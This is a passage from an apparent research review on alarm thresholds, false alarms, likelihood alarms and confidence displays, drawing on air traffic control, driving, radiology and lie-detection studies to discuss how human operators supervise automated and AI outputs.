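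The experiments support a fairly low alert threshold, but only where real problems are common. About half of the aircraft were on a collision course, and 72% of the alerts were still true at the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems in which most alerts are false.

### How often people respond

In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described a common response to unreliable alarms as probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true. This is rarely the best strategy. Suppose that 70% of alarms are true and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

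Two experiments suggest that people do not closely follow the penalties for errors when deciding whether to respond to an alarm. In the first, reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while a monitor checked finished containers. They could respond to an alarm by repairing the container, but had no other information about the container. They lost two points for each needless repair and each missed fault. Only 43% of the two-level alarms were true, so ignoring them all would have lost the fewest points. The students responded to 38 of 68, or 56%.

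The second experiment, reported in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), used different scoring. Thirty students did a tracking task and managed a set of pumps while an alarm monitored two engines, and they could check the engine readings before deciding what to do. Only 18% of the two-level alarms were true, but students lost three points for ignoring a real problem. Under the full scoring rules, any alarm with more than a 14% chance of being true was worth checking, so the students should have checked all the two-level alarms, but they checked about 54% of them.

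The best strategy was to ignore every alarm in the first experiment and to check every alarm in the second, yet both groups responded to slightly more than half. The calculation of the best strategy leaves out the time that checks took from other tasks, which may partly explain why the second group did not check more alarms. Still, a designer who sets an alarm threshold by weighing misses against false alarms should not assume that operators will weigh them the same way.

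Operators who can see the evidence behind an alarm can check it before deciding whether to obey or ignore it. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier studies and separated people who followed an alarm blindly from people who checked it first. Blind compliance rose by about 7 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the positive predictive value, and blind reliance rose by about 9 points for each 10-point rise in the negative predictive value. People checked more when the automation was less accurate, so a fall in blind compliance can be sensible, but it becomes dangerous when operators also stop checking.

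### The evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

After repeated false alarms, operators respond late, respond less often or switch the alarm off. This loss of compliance is called the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek and colleagues cite laboratory work by Getty and colleagues, who found slower responses when fewer than half of the alarms were true.

Hospitals are the best-known example outside the laboratory. Ruskin and colleagues describe a study that counted 8,975 alarms during 25 heart operations, or 359 per operation and about 1.2 a minute. Equipment makers set medical alarms to detect almost everything, so most alarms need no action. In a video study published by Bonafide and colleagues in 2015, nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly when, in the previous two hours, they had heard more alarms that needed no action. That fits the cry-wolf effect, but nurses who hear many alarms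 may also be busier.

Sometimes an alarm is silenced for the whole crew because of false alarms. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, a combustible-gas alarm had been inhibited for a year before the 2010 explosion so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), three experienced controllers reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come too close. The alerts came from 11 months of traffic in West African upper airspace. The controllers judged 313 of them (99.4%) to be false, a rate among the highest reported, although the abstract gives it as 99.9%.

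| Aircraft actually involved | Alerts | True alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 0 |
| One | 229 | 0 |
| Two | 57 | 2 |

Most of the false alerts occurred because the system failed to combine radar data with the position that an aircraft broadcasts. It displayed one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said that false alerts increased their workload and 38% said that they reduced situation awareness. 27% said they usually simply inhibited the alert, while the others said they analysed it before acknowledging it.

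The controllers' trust suffered even though there was less than one alert a day. The study gives little evidence about whether they would miss a real conflict, because none of the alerts led to an incident and only two were true, which is too few to compare response times. The controllers also had other, more accurate alarms that warned them earlier.

The largest field study of the question found no cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, 47% of which were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore a true one or respond to it late, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

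An earlier FAA study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), also found that controllers often acted before an alert. It matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and to 44% in facilities closer to airports. None of these unanswered alerts led to an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time.

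Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts were unnecessary, much higher than 47%. The difference is probably mainly due to how the studies define an unnecessary alert. An alert can be correct under the system's rules and still give the controller no new information, so the rate is higher when such alerts are counted as unnecessary.

Controllers probably respond differently from the students repairing containers in the laboratory because the students had only the alarm to go on. A controller watches the traffic, knows which aircraft will soon turn and can usually see why an alert has sounded. Ruskin and colleagues also credit controllers' professionalism and constant involvement in the task, and raise the possibility that false alerts sometimes improve situation awareness by drawing attention to aircraft that are close together.

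The effect of a warning's reliability may also depend on how much time operators have. In a simulation that Ruskin and colleagues review, people received a warning either 15 or 5 seconds before a possible collision. Reliability clearly affected how quickly they responded to the 15-second warning but made little difference to the 5-second one. People only had to watch the situation after the early warning, whereas they had to act immediately after the late one. False alarms may therefore harm responses to early warnings most, because operators can put off checking these warnings.

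An operator who supervises a model may be in a position more like the students' than the controllers'. If the screen shows only an answer and an alert, the operator cannot tell at a glance whether the alert is justified. Before citing the air-traffic findings to defend a high false-alarm rate, a designer should check that operators can see the work independently of the alerts and are involved enough to notice problems before an alert appears.

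### When ignoring an alarm is sensible

The cost rule for setting a threshold can also be used to decide when an operator should ignore an alert. With the costs in the previous section's example, the operator should ignore an alert that has less than about a 3.3% chance of being true.

By that standard, only 0.6% of the West African conflict alerts were true. A quick look is worthwhile even when nearly all alerts are false, provided the screen shows what caused them. A collision could kill hundreds of people, and a controller needs only a few seconds to see that both labels belong to the same aircraft.

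Operators can also reasonably ignore an alert about a problem they have already solved. A controller who has just told one aircraft to climb learns nothing from a warning based on its old path. Counting every unanswered alert as a lapse would penalise controllers for acting early. Employers should instead check whether the operator had already acted or had other evidence that nothing was wrong.

Suppressing an alarm is riskier than ignoring a single alert, because the next one may be real. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a function like a snooze button. The controller could silence an alert known to be a nuisance, but it would return automatically if the situation met further criteria, for example if the aircraft continued to converge.

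An alarm that operators have good reason to ignore is still a fault in the system. In the West African case, false alerts occurred because position data were combined incorrectly and because controllers closed an aircraft's record before it left their airspace. The remedy was to correct both problems, which telling operators to take every alert seriously would not do.

### How reliable an aid must be

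Designers often hear that an automated aid must be right about 70% of the time to be better than no aid. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who compared people's performance with and without imperfect aids in 16 studies. They scored each of 35 comparisons by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

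Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a better measure. Scores based on significance treat a result just inside the usual cut-off as entirely different from one just outside it, and they depend on how many people took part. Rein and colleagues used the size of each effect instead, in 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and obtained this line:

effect of the aid (*d*) = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

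The line crosses zero at a reliability of 65%, but repeatedly resampling the data gave a 95% interval of 39% to 72% for the crossing point. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

The crossing point could not be estimated without two studies by the same research group, which supplied all the results in which aids made performance worse. The type of task also matters. Aids that were right 67% of the time helped greatly in an artificial visual search, while the 60% aid prone to false alarms greatly harmed students' performance in simulated flight. Certified air traffic controllers gained almost nothing from a 67% aid but a moderate amount from a 75% aid.

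Reliability, like a classifier's accuracy, is also misleading when problems are rare, because an alarm that never sounded would easily exceed the 70% mark.

Rein and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied their result to the FAA's Conflict Probe, a tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool's reliability was above the interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below the interval when they counted none. They could not use the positive predictive value instead, because the studies showed no clear relationship between that value and the benefit of an aid.

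A supplier's claim of more than 70% reliability is therefore weak evidence that an alarm will help. Wickens and Colcombe also warn that people may keep depending on a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it. The employer needs to compare its own operators with and without the alarm, because skilled operators have less to gain from it than novices and more to lose from interruptions.

### What an interruption costs

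Even a true alarm interrupts the operator, who has to notice it, stop the current task, deal with the alarm and then resume the task. The 19 to 49 seconds per alarm reported for process plants is handling time, so it may not include time lost afterwards.

Auditory and visual alarms interrupt people differently. An operator can hear an alarm while looking elsewhere, so a sound may add information without making the operator look away from another task. But it may also draw attention from that task immediately, whether or not the task can wait. Wickens and Colcombe found signs of both effects, using a synthesised voice as the auditory alert and a change in the colour of the traffic display's border as the visual alert.

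| | Voice | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal numbers of false alarms and misses** | | |
| Accuracy in detecting conflicts (sensitivity, *d*′) | 2.14 | 1.37 |
| Tracking error | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| **Four false alarms for every miss** | | |
| Accuracy in detecting conflicts (sensitivity, *d*′) | 3.41 | 3.34 |
| Response time | 8.9 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Tracking error | 250 | 239 |

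When false alarms and misses were equally common, the voice improved accuracy without measurably worsening tracking. With more false alarms, pilots responded 0.6 seconds sooner to the voice, but their tracking error was about 5% higher. The differences in the second experiment were only marginally significant. The response times include the time the pilots took to judge the conflict, so they do not measure how quickly people notice a sound.

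The pilots received three or four alerts a minute, far above the limits recommended for process plants. At lower rates, sound may add little disruption. It may still be wise to reserve sound for urgent alerts and show the others silently where the operator will see them between tasks.

A visual alert also has to be easy to notice. Ruskin and colleagues describe an experiment in which air traffic displays used either a standard visual alarm or a more conspicuous one with a text label and four moving chevrons. People did better on a separate listening task with the conspicuous alarm. The researchers believe the clearer design left more attention for the sounds.

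Resuming work can be difficult because the operator may have been holding a plan in mind. Carrying out that plan depends on prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. Ruskin and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions from alarms that need no action can make a controller forget an essential instruction. The harm may appear minutes later in a task unrelated to the alarm, so a test that measures only response times will not detect it.

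Returning to the interrupted task can add considerably to the time an alert takes. If an operator receives 12 alerts an hour, each taking a minute, and needs another 15 seconds to find their place after each one, the alerts take up a quarter of the hour instead of a fifth. Designers can reduce this added time by keeping the interrupted task on the screen and holding less urgent alerts until the operator completes a step.

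Alarms can also startle or surprise operators. Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Surprise occurs when events do not match expectations, so even a quiet alert can cause it. Diack and colleagues link both reactions to late or inaccurate responses among operators who rely too heavily on automation. The first alarm in weeks may be especially surprising, so operators still need to practise responding to real alarms even if false ones become rarer.

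Alarms can also add stress without helping. Ruskin and colleagues cite a study in which even perfectly reliable alarms raised stress during an abnormal event. They consider this a particular problem when the operator is already dealing with the fault. In another experiment they describe, people disabled auditory signals to reduce their workload. A sound that starts quietly and becomes more insistent only if the situation worsens could reduce both startle and the temptation to switch it off.

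### Alarms with several levels

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable a real problem is. For example, an amber warning may mean that a fault is possible and a red alarm that it is very likely. The operator can respond quickly to red alarms and postpone or ignore some amber ones. Allendoerfer and colleagues also recommend graded alerts, but graded by urgency rather than likelihood. An unlikely collision may be seconds away and a nearly certain one several minutes away, so a single colour scale cannot clearly show both likelihood and urgency.

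Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz published an early test of likelihood alarms in 1988. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people responded better to the alerted task with a likelihood alarm when they were also doing a difficult tracking task. The alarm did not change how well they tracked.

Bustamante and Bliss found a larger benefit. Their two-level alarm gave 18 true and 82 false alarms in a session. The likelihood version used the same lower threshold but labelled 16 of the alarms "danger" and the other 84 "warning". Of these, 14 of the "danger" alarms and 4 of the "warning" alarms were true. Each student used both versions.

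| | Two-level alarm | Likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms checked | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms checked | 54% | 27% |
| All alarms checked | 54% | 37% |

The students checked fewer alarms but found more real problems. The number of true alarms they checked rose more when workload was high. The remaining risk is in the lower alarm level, because 4 of the 18 real problems had a label that was right only 5% of the time.

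Experiments in Berlin with the simulated chemical plant show a similar shift. In an earlier one, students responded to about 70% of the alarms from a two-level system. With a third level, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues then compared two, three and four levels with 44 students. Every system sent 68 alerts for 100 containers, and students responded as follows:

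| System | Level and share true | Alerts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red, 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red, 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow, 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red, 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber, 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow, 18% | 34 | 1 |

The number of levels includes the green signal for a good container. Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. Assuming they could not tell true alerts from false ones at the same level, the response rates imply about 35 wrong decisions with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four.

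Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the systems, which matters in workplaces where a miss is much worse than an unnecessary check. Performance on the ordering task did not improve, although it had in the earlier experiment.

The fourth level may not have been necessary. Students responded to nearly all the red alarms, most of the amber ones and almost none of the yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students had mentally reduced the four levels to two. If so, a two-level alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases might have worked just as well. It would have sent 34 alerts, about 68% of them true. Responding to every alert would have produced about 17 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the students made with four levels.

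Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a likelihood alarm that added a "maybe" signal between silence and a conflict alert. In the first experiment, this alarm increased tracking error by about 7%, especially when the alert was visual. In the second, it made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult.

The main reason may be that the extra level gave the pilots little new information. The table compares how often alerts were true in the three studies.

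| Study | Two-level alarm | Highest alert level | Lowest alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bustamante and Bliss | 18% | 88% | 5% |
| Wiczorek and colleagues, three levels | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% |

In the first two studies, a red alarm was much more likely to be true than an ordinary two-level alarm, so students had good reason to treat it differently. In the pilots' experiments, the highest alarm level was hardly more reliable than the ordinary alarm, and a "maybe" alarm was true about half the time, so the pilots learned little from the extra signal they had to distinguish.

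They could also judge a conflict for themselves on a traffic display. The students in Berlin had only the label, and those in the engine task had to leave their other work to see the readings. A likelihood label is most valuable when checking is slow or impossible. This may also explain the conflicting results on workload, since useful labels save a busy operator unnecessary checks, while uninformative ones add work.

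The label's benefit also depends on whether operators can learn the alarm's record without it. In Schuler's experiments, people given likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those without it, because everyone received feedback after each decision. Operators often get no such feedback, so they may need the information more. Participants received figures for the alarm as a whole, so the experiments did not test separate warning levels.

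Before adding an extra alert level, designers can check its usefulness by calculating how often alerts at each level would be true. In the previous section's worked design, the lower threshold produces 60 alerts an hour, 14% of them true. Splitting them at a 10% probability of error would give 20 stronger alerts, 32% of them true, and 40 weaker ones, 5% of them true. Those levels differ enough to guide operators, but an operator who learned to ignore the weaker alerts would miss two errors an hour.

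## Whether confidence alarms and displays improve decisions

A confidence display shows the operator a number, a bar or a symbol that changes as the machine works. Researchers have tested these displays and confidence-based alarms on pilots, drivers, doctors and members of the public. They measure success in three ways, and a display can succeed on one and fail on another.

- **Matched trust:** people trust the machine more when it is reliable and less when it is not.
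- **Better joint decisions:** the person and the machine together get more cases right.
- **Better detection of rare failures:** the person notices an occasional breakdown and handles it in time.

### Pilots and icing

An experiment with instructor pilots provides some of the best evidence that a confidence display can improve decisions. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half saw its current confidence and how that confidence had changed.

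The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Reversing matters because wing ice and tail ice require nearly opposite recoveries, so persisting with the wrong one can make a stall worse.

Both trust and decisions improved, even though the comparison group also had information about the network's reliability. The pilots also had evidence from how the aircraft handled, and a low confidence score may have made them readier to act on it. The experiment provides weaker evidence about rare failures, because pilots in an icing study expect ice.

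### Drivers who have to take over

Some automated cars let the driver do something else until the car issues a takeover request, an alert to take control. In experiments, the request usually comes 5 to 7 seconds before a collision would occur. A display of the car's uncertainty is meant to make drivers look up before the request.

*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes two experiments from 2013 that support this idea. In one, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath displayed a face with an uncertain expression in unclear situations, and drivers who saw it had more time left before a collision when the automation failed. In the other, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues showed the car's uncertainty as seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers with the bars took over faster than drivers without them, even though they spent longer looking away from the road and doing other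 tasks.

Kunze and colleagues then tested a more detailed display on 34 drivers in a simulator. For half of them, the instrument panel showed a stylised heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog reduced visibility from about a kilometre to 90 metres. All the drivers did a visual search task on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes. In thick fog, the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

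| | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first response | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The difference in response time was not significant, but the other two were. Drivers with the display therefore took over more safely, probably because they already knew what was around them. In the 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, they had shifted about 22 percentage points of their gaze from the search task, mostly to the road. They had also answered more situation-awareness questions correctly when the researchers paused the simulation earlier in the drive.

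Drivers with the display also matched their trust to the conditions better. They trusted the car less as visibility fell, while the trust ratings of drivers without the display did not change. Both groups could see the fog, so the display probably helped by linking the fog to the car's reliability. A short explanation that fog impairs the sensors might have had some of the same effect, but the experiment had no group that received only an explanation.

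Drivers who had the display also reported significantly more effort and spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. They completed fewer search tasks even in clear weather, because they had to keep checking whether the heartbeat had changed. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would continue to make this effort over longer periods if the car kept driving safely, and suggest displays that people can notice without looking directly at them.

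A short request to watch the road may be less tiring than a display that drivers have to keep checking. *Beyond mere takeover requests* (2019) describes an experiment in which 41 drivers played tablet games in a simulated automated car. Twelve seconds before each pedestrian crossing, a voice asked them to monitor the road. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, leaving five seconds to avoid a collision. In another drive, the same drivers got only the takeover request.

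The drivers looked up when asked to monitor, then responded faster to the takeover request and kept a longer time to collision than when they got only the takeover request. They also reported lower workload and more trust, even though three of the five crossings had no pedestrians. Part of the benefit came from having 12 seconds' notice instead of five. The system could base its monitoring requests on a map of risky places, so designers can offer this kind of warning even when the automation has no useful confidence score.

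When warnings of low confidence rarely precede a failure, drivers may stop preparing for one. Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) tested this in *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, with 34 people on a 32-minute simulated motorway drive. The drive contained 16 stretches where the car might lose track of its lane. Every notification matched a real need to take over for some drivers, but few did for others. The researchers also varied whether drivers could see why the car was drifting, and whether it drifted towards busy traffic or a wide shoulder.

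Drivers were least likely to take over before the drift began when the notifications matched failures poorly and the cause was hard to see. Some drivers in these conditions also responded later. This pattern was the same whether the car drifted towards traffic or the shoulder. Tijerina and colleagues interpret it as a cry-wolf effect, but the study had only 34 drivers across eight combinations of conditions, or about four per combination.

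Drivers rated the notifications as useful and acceptable in every condition, including those in which they responded worst. An employer that judges an alarm by a satisfaction survey could therefore keep one that operators have learned to ignore.

Most of these driving experiments lasted less than a few hours, so they cannot show whether people still use a confidence display after months of uneventful driving. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, by Jansen, Colley and colleagues, studied 50 people over three days. But the participants watched videos of automated driving and reported their perceptions, and such reports are weak evidence of how people would respond to a failure.

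### Radiologists and alerts about unusual confidence

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) found no improvement in decisions. They first interviewed four radiologists and four other physicians who had used mock-ups of an AI system to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The mock-ups flagged very high or very low confidence, unfamiliar images, and odd explanations, such as a heat map that highlighted an area outside the lungs.

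Seven of the eight participants wanted the high-confidence alert. Several said it would make them reconsider when they disagreed with the AI, though two worried it would bias them towards the AI's answer. All the non-radiologists wanted the low-confidence alert, while the radiologists were divided. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists depend on the AI more and so gain more from knowing when it is less reliable.

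In the second study, 33 radiologists each judged nine X-rays with confidence alerts and nine comparable ones without. They first rated each X-ray on a seven-point scale without the AI's help, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could change their rating. Each set included two answers with a confidence of 96% or 99% and two with 51% or 56%. The researchers tested whether the alerts moved the radiologists closer to the correct answer.

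The alerts made no significant difference, whether confidence was high or low and whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists also had no significant preference for the version with alerts. Radensky and colleagues offer three explanations.

- The confidence figures were already extreme, so radiologists could recognise 99% or 51% as unusual without an alert.
- The X-rays were probably easy, because the researchers kept only those on which all the experts who labelled them agreed. The participants' first answers were right for about seven of every eight X-rays with unusual confidence, which left little to improve.
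- The alerts were more concise than in the first study and may have been too subtle.

The study therefore tested the effect of adding an alert to a visible confidence figure, and does not show whether the figure itself was useful. Each of the four comparisons also used only one pair of X-rays per radiologist, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

An alert might also help at work by prompting a doctor to gather more evidence, which the experiment did not allow. In the interviews, some physicians said that disagreeing with a highly confident AI would make them look for earlier images, more of the patient's history or another opinion. The participants in the second study had no patient history to consult.

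### People who reject confident judgments

Operators can also make a good model's results worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to decide whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Each account came with a judgment from a fictitious AI, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same kind of slider. The AI was 89% accurate for half of the participants and 54% accurate for the other half.

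Loconte and colleagues found that participants moved further from an accurate AI's judgments as its confidence rose, especially when it labelled an account a lie. The researchers had expected the opposite.

The way the researchers measured disagreement explains some of this pattern. A participant who ignored the AI's confidence and set the slider to 10 for every account would still be 15 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 55 points from a confident one at −45.

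Accuracy is better evidence that people's changes did harm. The table shows the AUROC, which here is how often a true account gets a higher rating than a false one.

| | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| People using the AI | 0.76 | 0.57 |

People did much worse than the accurate AI alone, and not significantly better than the inaccurate one. But earlier research found that untrained people detect lies no better than chance, so participants with the accurate AI probably did better than they would have without help. Whether the arrangement counts as a success therefore depends on whether the alternative is an unaided person or an unsupervised model.

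Participants who thought they could outperform the AI tended to disagree with it more. Loconte and colleagues also point to people's general assumption that others are honest and to the social consequences of accusing someone of lying. Insurance fraud reviewers may be similarly reluctant to accept an accusation, although the participants were online volunteers whose decisions affected nobody.

An earlier experiment on lie detection had an even worse result. According to Loconte and colleagues, Kleinberg and Verschuere found in 2021 that a model was 69% accurate on its own, but that accuracy fell to around chance when people could overrule or adjust its judgments.

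The researchers made confidence unrelated to correctness in both the X-ray study and Loconte's lie-detection experiment. Half of the very confident X-ray answers were wrong, as were half of the very unsure ones. In Loconte's experiment, confidence was random, so an accusation at −45 was no more likely to be right than one at −5. This design isolates how people react to a confidence figure, but it cannot show how much they would gain from one that predicted errors.

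### Why matched trust may not improve decisions

In experiments by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people predicted whether someone's income exceeded a certain amount, with help from a model. Showing the model's confidence made people rely on the model more when it was more confident, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that, for accuracy to improve, people must also know something that makes up for the model's errors.

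In a hypothetical example, a model judges 100 cases. It has high confidence in 60, of which it gets 57 right, and low confidence in the other 40, of which it gets 23 right, so on its own it is right in 80 cases. An operator whose trust perfectly matches the model's confidence accepts the 60 high-confidence answers and decides the other 40 cases without the model.

| Operator's accuracy on the 40 uncertain cases | Cases right in total |
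|---|---|
| 50% | 77 |
| 57.5% | 80 |
| 75% | 87 |

The operator's trust is equally well matched in every row, but the result improves only if the operator is better than the model at the cases that are hard for the model. An operator who is as accurate as the model across all 100 cases may still struggle with the same 40, for example because those X-rays are blurred.

People who reject a wrong suggestion must still find the right answer. Radensky and colleagues describe a study by Suresh and colleagues that showed people the probability a model gave to each possible answer. When these probabilities were low and similar, people were less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve. They may have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers, or rejected some correct recommendations.

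A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for counting correct decisions. Comparing how often people accept the automation's right and wrong outputs is better, but an employer also needs to know how often the final decision is right.

### Conditions that favour a gain

A confidence display is more likely to improve decisions if the operator has information the model lacks. The pilots could feel and see how the aircraft responded, and the drivers could see the road. A reviewer who sees only the text given to the model may have no extra information.

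This creates a difficulty for training and staffing. The less expert physicians were keener on Radensky's alerts, and less experienced drivers benefited most in later simulator work on displays of uncertainty for separate driving functions. But inexperienced people may be less able to correct the machine once they know its confidence is low. An alert may therefore help them in driving, where looking up and braking is often enough, but not in diagnosis.

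For a confidence display to help, the model also has to be wrong more often when its confidence is low. Suppose the model in the example is right 80% of the time at both levels of confidence. It then gets 48 of the 60 confident answers right and 32 of the 40 uncertain ones, for a total of 80. If an operator who is 75% accurate follows the display and takes over the uncertain cases, the operator gets 30 of them right, and the total falls to 78.

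That is close to what an operator would face with the programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, whose estimates separated successes from failures hardly better than chance. None of the experiments described in this section used a language model, so their results may not apply to how people respond when an assistant writes that it is "fairly sure". A developer should check whether such phrases predict errors before testing whether operators understand them.

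Operators need time to use what the display shows them. Mok, Johns and colleagues found in 2017 that almost all drivers crashed when they had only two seconds to take over. Other research found that drivers' situation awareness kept improving with up to 20 seconds of preparation. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence can give operators more time because it lets a robot report its competence before the task starts. Israelsen and colleagues argue that the method already has clear benefits and refer to separate studies with people, but their own tests use simulations without human operators.

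Researchers could test such a report by asking dispatchers whether to send a delivery robot, delay it or drive it remotely. They would compare dispatchers who see the robot's own estimate with others who know only its past success rate, as McGuirl and Sarter did with pilots. They should count both failed deliveries and needless delays, because a dispatcher who cancels every doubtful trip will prevent failures without making good use of the robot.

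### Whether silence makes people check less

The experiment in *Beyond mere takeover requests* included a third drive to test whether drivers took the absence of an alarm to mean they did not need to act. The car again asked drivers to monitor the road before a crossing, and pedestrians walked out, but the car issued no takeover request. Drivers responded later than when it did issue one, and some did not respond at all.

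The drivers had been asked to watch the road and could see the pedestrians. But in the earlier drives the car had always issued a takeover request when they needed to act, so they had reason to think it would stop when it issued none. The drive without the takeover request always came last, so fatigue or boredom may have added to the delay. Even so, a first warning does not ensure that people will act without a second one.

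The evidence from continuous displays is mixed. With the uncertainty bars, Helldin's drivers spent more time looking away from the road but took over faster. Drivers with Kunze's heartbeat display did fewer side tasks even when it showed the lowest uncertainty, and in clear weather they trusted the car no more than the comparison group did. A display that people have to look at may therefore lead them to check more, which takes effort, while an audible alarm lets them look away.

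Checking outputs less when they trigger no alert can be sensible. In the worked design for setting a threshold, about one in 150 of the outputs that triggered no alert at the 3.3% threshold was wrong. Under the design's assumptions, checking one of these outputs would take one minute and save only 0.2 minutes on average. If an error were ten times as serious, the same check would save two minutes on average and be worth making.

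But an operator who never checks outputs that triggered no alarm cannot notice if the alarm starts to miss more errors, so employers should still require some random checks. The display can also show when the detector has stopped working. Operators should also practise with failures that trigger no alarm. A driver who has seen the car approach a pedestrian without issuing a takeover request has better reason to keep a foot near the brake than one who has only read about it in a manual.

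## Using both supports together and testing the result

An alarm helps only if the operator has the capacity to respond to it. In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, 20 people guided simulated aircraft while listening for alarm tones. They missed 2% of the tones when they only had to listen, 29% when they also had a few aircraft to guide, and 46% when they had more.

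Pupil size just before a tone predicted whether a participant would miss it. An estimate of the operator's state could therefore help a system decide whether to sound an alarm, wait or alert someone else.

### How load changes the threshold

Under the rule used earlier, an alarm should sound when the probability of error is above *c* / (*r* × *L*). If an alarm takes one minute (*c*), the operator corrects 60% of the errors that alarms flag (*r*) and an uncorrected error wastes 50 minutes (*L*), the threshold is about 3%. Suppose the operator becomes overloaded, so that each alarm delays urgent work and counts as three ordinary minutes, and the operator corrects only 20% of the flagged errors. The threshold then rises to 3 / (0.2 × 50), or 30%.

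The tone experiment supports a smaller rise. Participants heard 71% of the tones under low load and 54% under high load. A proportional drop would lower *r* from 0.6 to about 0.45 and give a threshold of 13%. For *r* to fall to 0.2, busy operators would also have to misjudge many of the alerts they do hear, which may happen where they already distrust the alarm. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* cites research in which false alarms made pilots mistrust alarms, especially under high workload.

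The next table applies the overloaded operator's values to the earlier worked design, in which a model makes 12 errors in 600 outputs an hour. In the last row, a colleague with time to spare handles the alerts, spends two minutes on each, and corrects 60% of the errors.

| Response to overload | Alerts per hour | Errors corrected per hour | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | 0 | 600 |
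| Keep the 3.3% threshold | 60 | 1.7 | 696 |
| Raise the threshold to 30% | 8 | 0.8 | 584 |
| Send alerts above 6.7% to a colleague | 20 | 3.8 | 448 |

Keeping the usual threshold is worse than having no alarm. Raising it is better but saves only 16 minutes out of 600, because more than 11 of the 12 errors still get through. The colleague makes a much larger difference than any change to the overloaded operator's threshold.

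Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model of tasks that queue for human attention. When the queue is long, checking one output delays everything behind it. A rational reviewer therefore checks only the riskier outputs and spends less time on each, "reducing scrutiny precisely when it would matter the most". The model describes what reviewers should do to save time, but Bartolucci and Vivo did not test whether real reviewers do it.

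The danger is that overload and model errors often have the same cause. A storm that overloads a grid operator also produces conditions that were rare in the model's training data. Suppose the storm moves 48 more outputs an hour into the group with a 20% chance of error. These add nearly ten errors an hour, but none triggers an alert if the threshold is 30%. The operator hears fewer alarms than usual even though the model makes almost twice as many errors.

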